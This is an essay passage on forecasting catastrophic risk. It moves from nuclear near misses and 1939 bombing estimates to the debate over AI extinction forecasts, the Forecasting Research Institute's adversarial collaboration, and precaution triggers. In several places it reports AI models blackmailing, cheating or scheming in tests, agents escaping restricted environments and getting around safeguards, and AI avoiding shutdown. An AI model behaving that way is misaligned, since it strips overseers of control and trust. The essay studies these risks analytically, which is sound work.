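Near misses can also support optimism, since all of them ended safely, but how strongly depends on what stopped each one. In 1980 a worker dropped a heavy socket down an American missile silo and punctured a fuel tank. According to Arms Control Wonk (2019), the resulting explosion threw the silo's 740-ton cover 600 feet, but the nine-megaton warhead did not detonate. Its designers had built in safety features for accidents, so this is some evidence that those features work. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American superior's order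 that might have started a fight with Russian troops. Another officer might have obeyed, so his refusal is weaker evidence that the next crisis will end well.

Historians can also use crisis records to check whether deterrence worked as its supporters describe. In 1962 Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion. Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against a landing, but the Americans did not learn this until 1992, so those weapons could not have deterred them. After a week of secret discussion, however, Kennedy and some of the others recognised the danger of attacking and chose a naval blockade instead. The records therefore suggest that fear of escalation restrained Kennedy, but might not have done so if he had needed to decide on the first day.

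### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can also look wrong because people took precautions in response to it. In September 1939 the British government moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of the cities in a few days. Someone defending the pre-war casualty estimates could say that the evacuation is why far fewer people died than predicted.

We can check such a defence by asking how much the precaution would have had to achieve. The forecast of deaths per ton of bombs was at least ten times too high. To account for that error, evacuation and shelters would have had to save at least nine in ten of the people who would otherwise have died. But most Londoners had never left, and more than half of the evacuees had gone home by January 1940, months before the heavy bombing began. The precautions saved lives, but they can't explain most of the error.

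Comparing people who heeded a warning with people who ignored it also helps. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Sceptics note that countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries were using software that others had already fixed.

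A deliberate slowing of AI development might leave no comparison group, especially if every leading developer took part. If no disaster followed, supporters would say the slowdown had worked and opponents would say the danger had never existed. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing separate probabilities in advance for a world with a slowdown and a world without one. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast covers only a world without a slowdown.

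### The charge that extinction forecasts are unfalsifiable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will have goals very different from ours. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but also left them with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. They expect such an AI to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals once it is much more powerful than people.

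*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, makes the fullest case that this forecast can't be tested. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they want the theory to yield predictions about earlier systems, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields none. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that today's language models would exist or that models this capable would be fairly easy to make friendly, yet claimed afterwards that their theory had always allowed for both.

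Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore think training is more like a person's upbringing, which shapes values fairly predictably.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* also criticises the probabilities that AI researchers give for human extinction, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate them. By contrast, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, he used parish records, and anyone could repeat the sum.

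A claim can be hard to check and still be true. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of extinction is also easier to refute than its critics suggest. It would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence by current methods and people were still thriving alongside it decades later. But nobody could confirm the forecast afterwards, because nobody would be left. For the same reason, nobody could refute the opposite forecast, that advanced AI will not kill everyone, so its supporters can never receive a bad score, however overconfident they are.

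Another reply is that believers in the danger do make earlier predictions, but these distinguish them from only some of their opponents. They expected AI to become very capable soon, and people who expected it to stall have done badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a preprint arguing that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete was about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the same day. But other opponents, such as Barnett and colleagues, also expect very powerful AI, so rapid progress doesn't count against them.

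The two sides do differ about how AI will behave on the way to superintelligence:

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do models sometimes blackmail, cheat or scheme in tests? | They have alien drives | They copy human faults, and rarely | Both accept the incidents and dispute the cause |
| Will developers keep AI under control by fixing faults as they appear? | Only while AI is too weak to resist | Yes, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5 | Models follow instructions much better, but none is strong enough for a full test |
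| Will there be a long period in which AI can resist people but not defeat them? | We can't count on learning enough before it ends | Yes, and people will learn from it | Early evidence only |

Some early evidence comes from METR (2026), which grades incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and what it did to avoid detection. Examples of overreach include breaking out of a restricted test environment and getting around safeguards. Such incidents are a bad sign for current control, but they are also the kind of visible, non-fatal problem that Barnett and colleagues expect developers to learn from. Tracking whether such behaviour becomes rarer or better hidden in each new generation of models would be more informative.

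Barnett and colleagues' own explanation has the problem they criticise, because people have committed nearly every kind of wrong, so almost any AI misbehaviour could count as a human failing. To make the dispute testable, Barnett and colleagues would have to name a behaviour that would look alien to them, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to name a record of good behaviour that would reassure them.

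Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but without specific evidence we rightly dismiss the idea. We can dismiss it because we have long experience of coworkers and almost none of them are poisoners. We have no such experience of superintelligence, so the two sides are really arguing about the starting probability.

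### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky discussed this problem in *Forecasting transformative AI* when he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Many people feel that a forecast of transformative AI is too wild to believe without extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky restated that feeling as a low starting probability and asked where it came from.

One source for a starting probability is history. If humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Another source is the record of AI research, which began only in the 1950s. One report estimated a 13% chance of human-level AI by 2060 and a 20% chance by 2100, using little more than the length and scale of that research and its lack of success so far.

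Karnofsky's own estimates were much higher. For each starting point, we can calculate how many times more likely the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false to justify moving to Karnofsky's figure.

| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the most important century | 1 in 100,000 | At least 15% | 18,000 times |
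| This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | At least 15% | 180 times |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 times |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 20% | About two-thirds | 8 times |

Karnofsky argues that the lowest starting estimates fail to account for obvious facts, such as that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. The most common objection is that growth has been steady for 200 years and shows no sign of exploding. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable ground for scepticism about transformative AI before about 2036. But over thousands of years growth has mostly sped up, and one projection of that longer trend produces explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The evidence people demand for the same claim will therefore differ greatly depending on whether they start from the last 200 years or the last 10,000.

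This argument concerns whether AI will transform the world, which is only the first step in a forecast of extinction. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied whether people who disagree about AI risk could name early events that would bring their views closer together. The study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to study their own dispute. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field.

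The participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant every two weeks, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

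| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. If their reasoning was right, the warnings had begun to reduce the risk they described.

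Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed other opponents who had worked together in this way. About 34% of respondents reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The best crux due by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair of participants whose result was typical:

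| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The pair would move further apart if METR found the abilities, and closer together if it didn't. By the study's measure, the answer should close 5.35% of the gap on average, leaving about 21.5 points. (The study measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%.)

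Part of the reason is arithmetical, since someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. A confident sceptic must therefore expect to remain sceptical. The groups also trust different people. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether well-known safety researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030, but the answer would not change the typical sceptic's estimate at all. If the researchers did so, the gap between the groups would narrow. But both groups thought this unlikely, and the concerned group would become more worried if it didn't happen, so on average the answer should widen the disagreement.

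Much of what people argue about in the news turned out to be nearly irrelevant to the forecasts. Whether the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the typical member's estimate of the risk in either group. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem has probably settled that question. The typical sceptic had said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk to only 0.12%. The typical concerned participant's estimate would have been 20% after a yes, slightly lower than after a no.

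The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450, too late for anyone now alive to check.

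The definition of catastrophe matters too. In a comment on Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the focus on extinction because he thought it perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But sceptics and concerned participants still disagreed when the definition was less extreme. The typical sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the typical concerned participant gave 32%.

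### Comparing the costs of being wrong

Governments have to act while this disagreement continues, and they can do so without deciding who is right. A simple rule is to take a precaution if:

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, and we value the potential loss at 100 years of world economic output. At the sceptics' final risk estimate of 0.12%, the precaution would be worth up to 1.2% of one year's output, or more than $1 trillion. At the concerned group's 20%, it would be worth two years of output. Both groups should therefore support a precaution costing 1% of a year's output, but they would disagree about one costing six months' output. One sceptic in the study made the same point, saying that a 1% chance of AI killing most people and a 25% chance were both "too damn high"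 and called for the same policy.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that the larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. It defends this reasoning against critics who call extinction by AI a hypothetical risk and want to discuss only present harms. But a large enough loss could then justify any precaution against any imaginable danger, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* therefore calls for a defensible lower limit on the probability and a search for other dangers with an equal or larger expected loss. The precaution may also increase the risk, for example if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead.

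The same mistaken forecast can do little harm in one decision and great harm in another. Preparing for bombing, the British government provided 125 hospital beds for air-raid casualties for every one it turned out to need. The 744,000 unused beds were wasteful, but leaving that many wounded people without beds would have been far worse. Churchill thought the exaggerated forecast had a much more serious effect on foreign policy. In a 1941 note quoted by Biddle, he wrote that it had depressed British statesmen and played "a definite part" in their abandoning Czechoslovakia to Hitler in 1938. An assessor should therefore compare the consequences of error separately for each decision, because a forecast too weak to justify a concession may still justify buying beds.

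Some steps make sense whichever forecast is right. Radar and fighters would have helped Britain whether it faced a sudden knock-out blow or a long war. Hellman argues similarly for studying how nuclear accidents might unfold, since this can expose neglected dangers even if nobody can agree on the overall risk. Reliable communication between nuclear rivals is worth having whether the risk is 0.01% or 1% a year. For AI, protecting the most capable models from theft and testing them for dangerous abilities would help against criminals and hostile states even if no AI ever developed goals of its own.

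More expensive steps can wait for a trigger, an observation that people agree in advance will lead to a particular action. The Forecasting Research Institute's study provides some candidates:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance the group gave it | Change in catastrophe forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 0.1% to 1% |
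| AI kills large numbers of people in two incidents, the second worse than the first | Sceptics | 0.25% | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 25% to 40% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 25% to 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the goals people intend | Concerned | 5% | 25% to 2% |

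A good trigger comes early enough for the action to help, so a test result is a better trigger than a count of deaths. The trigger also needs an exact threshold. One sceptic pointed out that METR might find the dangerous abilities only in a very weak form, and developers would then have a strong incentive to say that the trigger had not really been met. An agreement should therefore name the test, the required score, who will judge the result, and what developers or governments must then do.

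Triggers should also be set for ending precautions, so that they don't continue just because nobody wants to be responsible for stopping them. If METR finds none of these abilities by the end of 2030, the typical concerned participant would lower their estimate only from 25% to about 23%. That is hardly enough to justify dropping a major safeguard, though several reassuring results together might be. The Home Office could have used such a rule in 1939, when figures from Barcelona showed about a quarter of the casualties per ton that it was planning for. If officials had agreed beforehand to recalculate the number of beds whenever new evidence differed from their estimate by more than half, they would have had to do so when those figures arrived.
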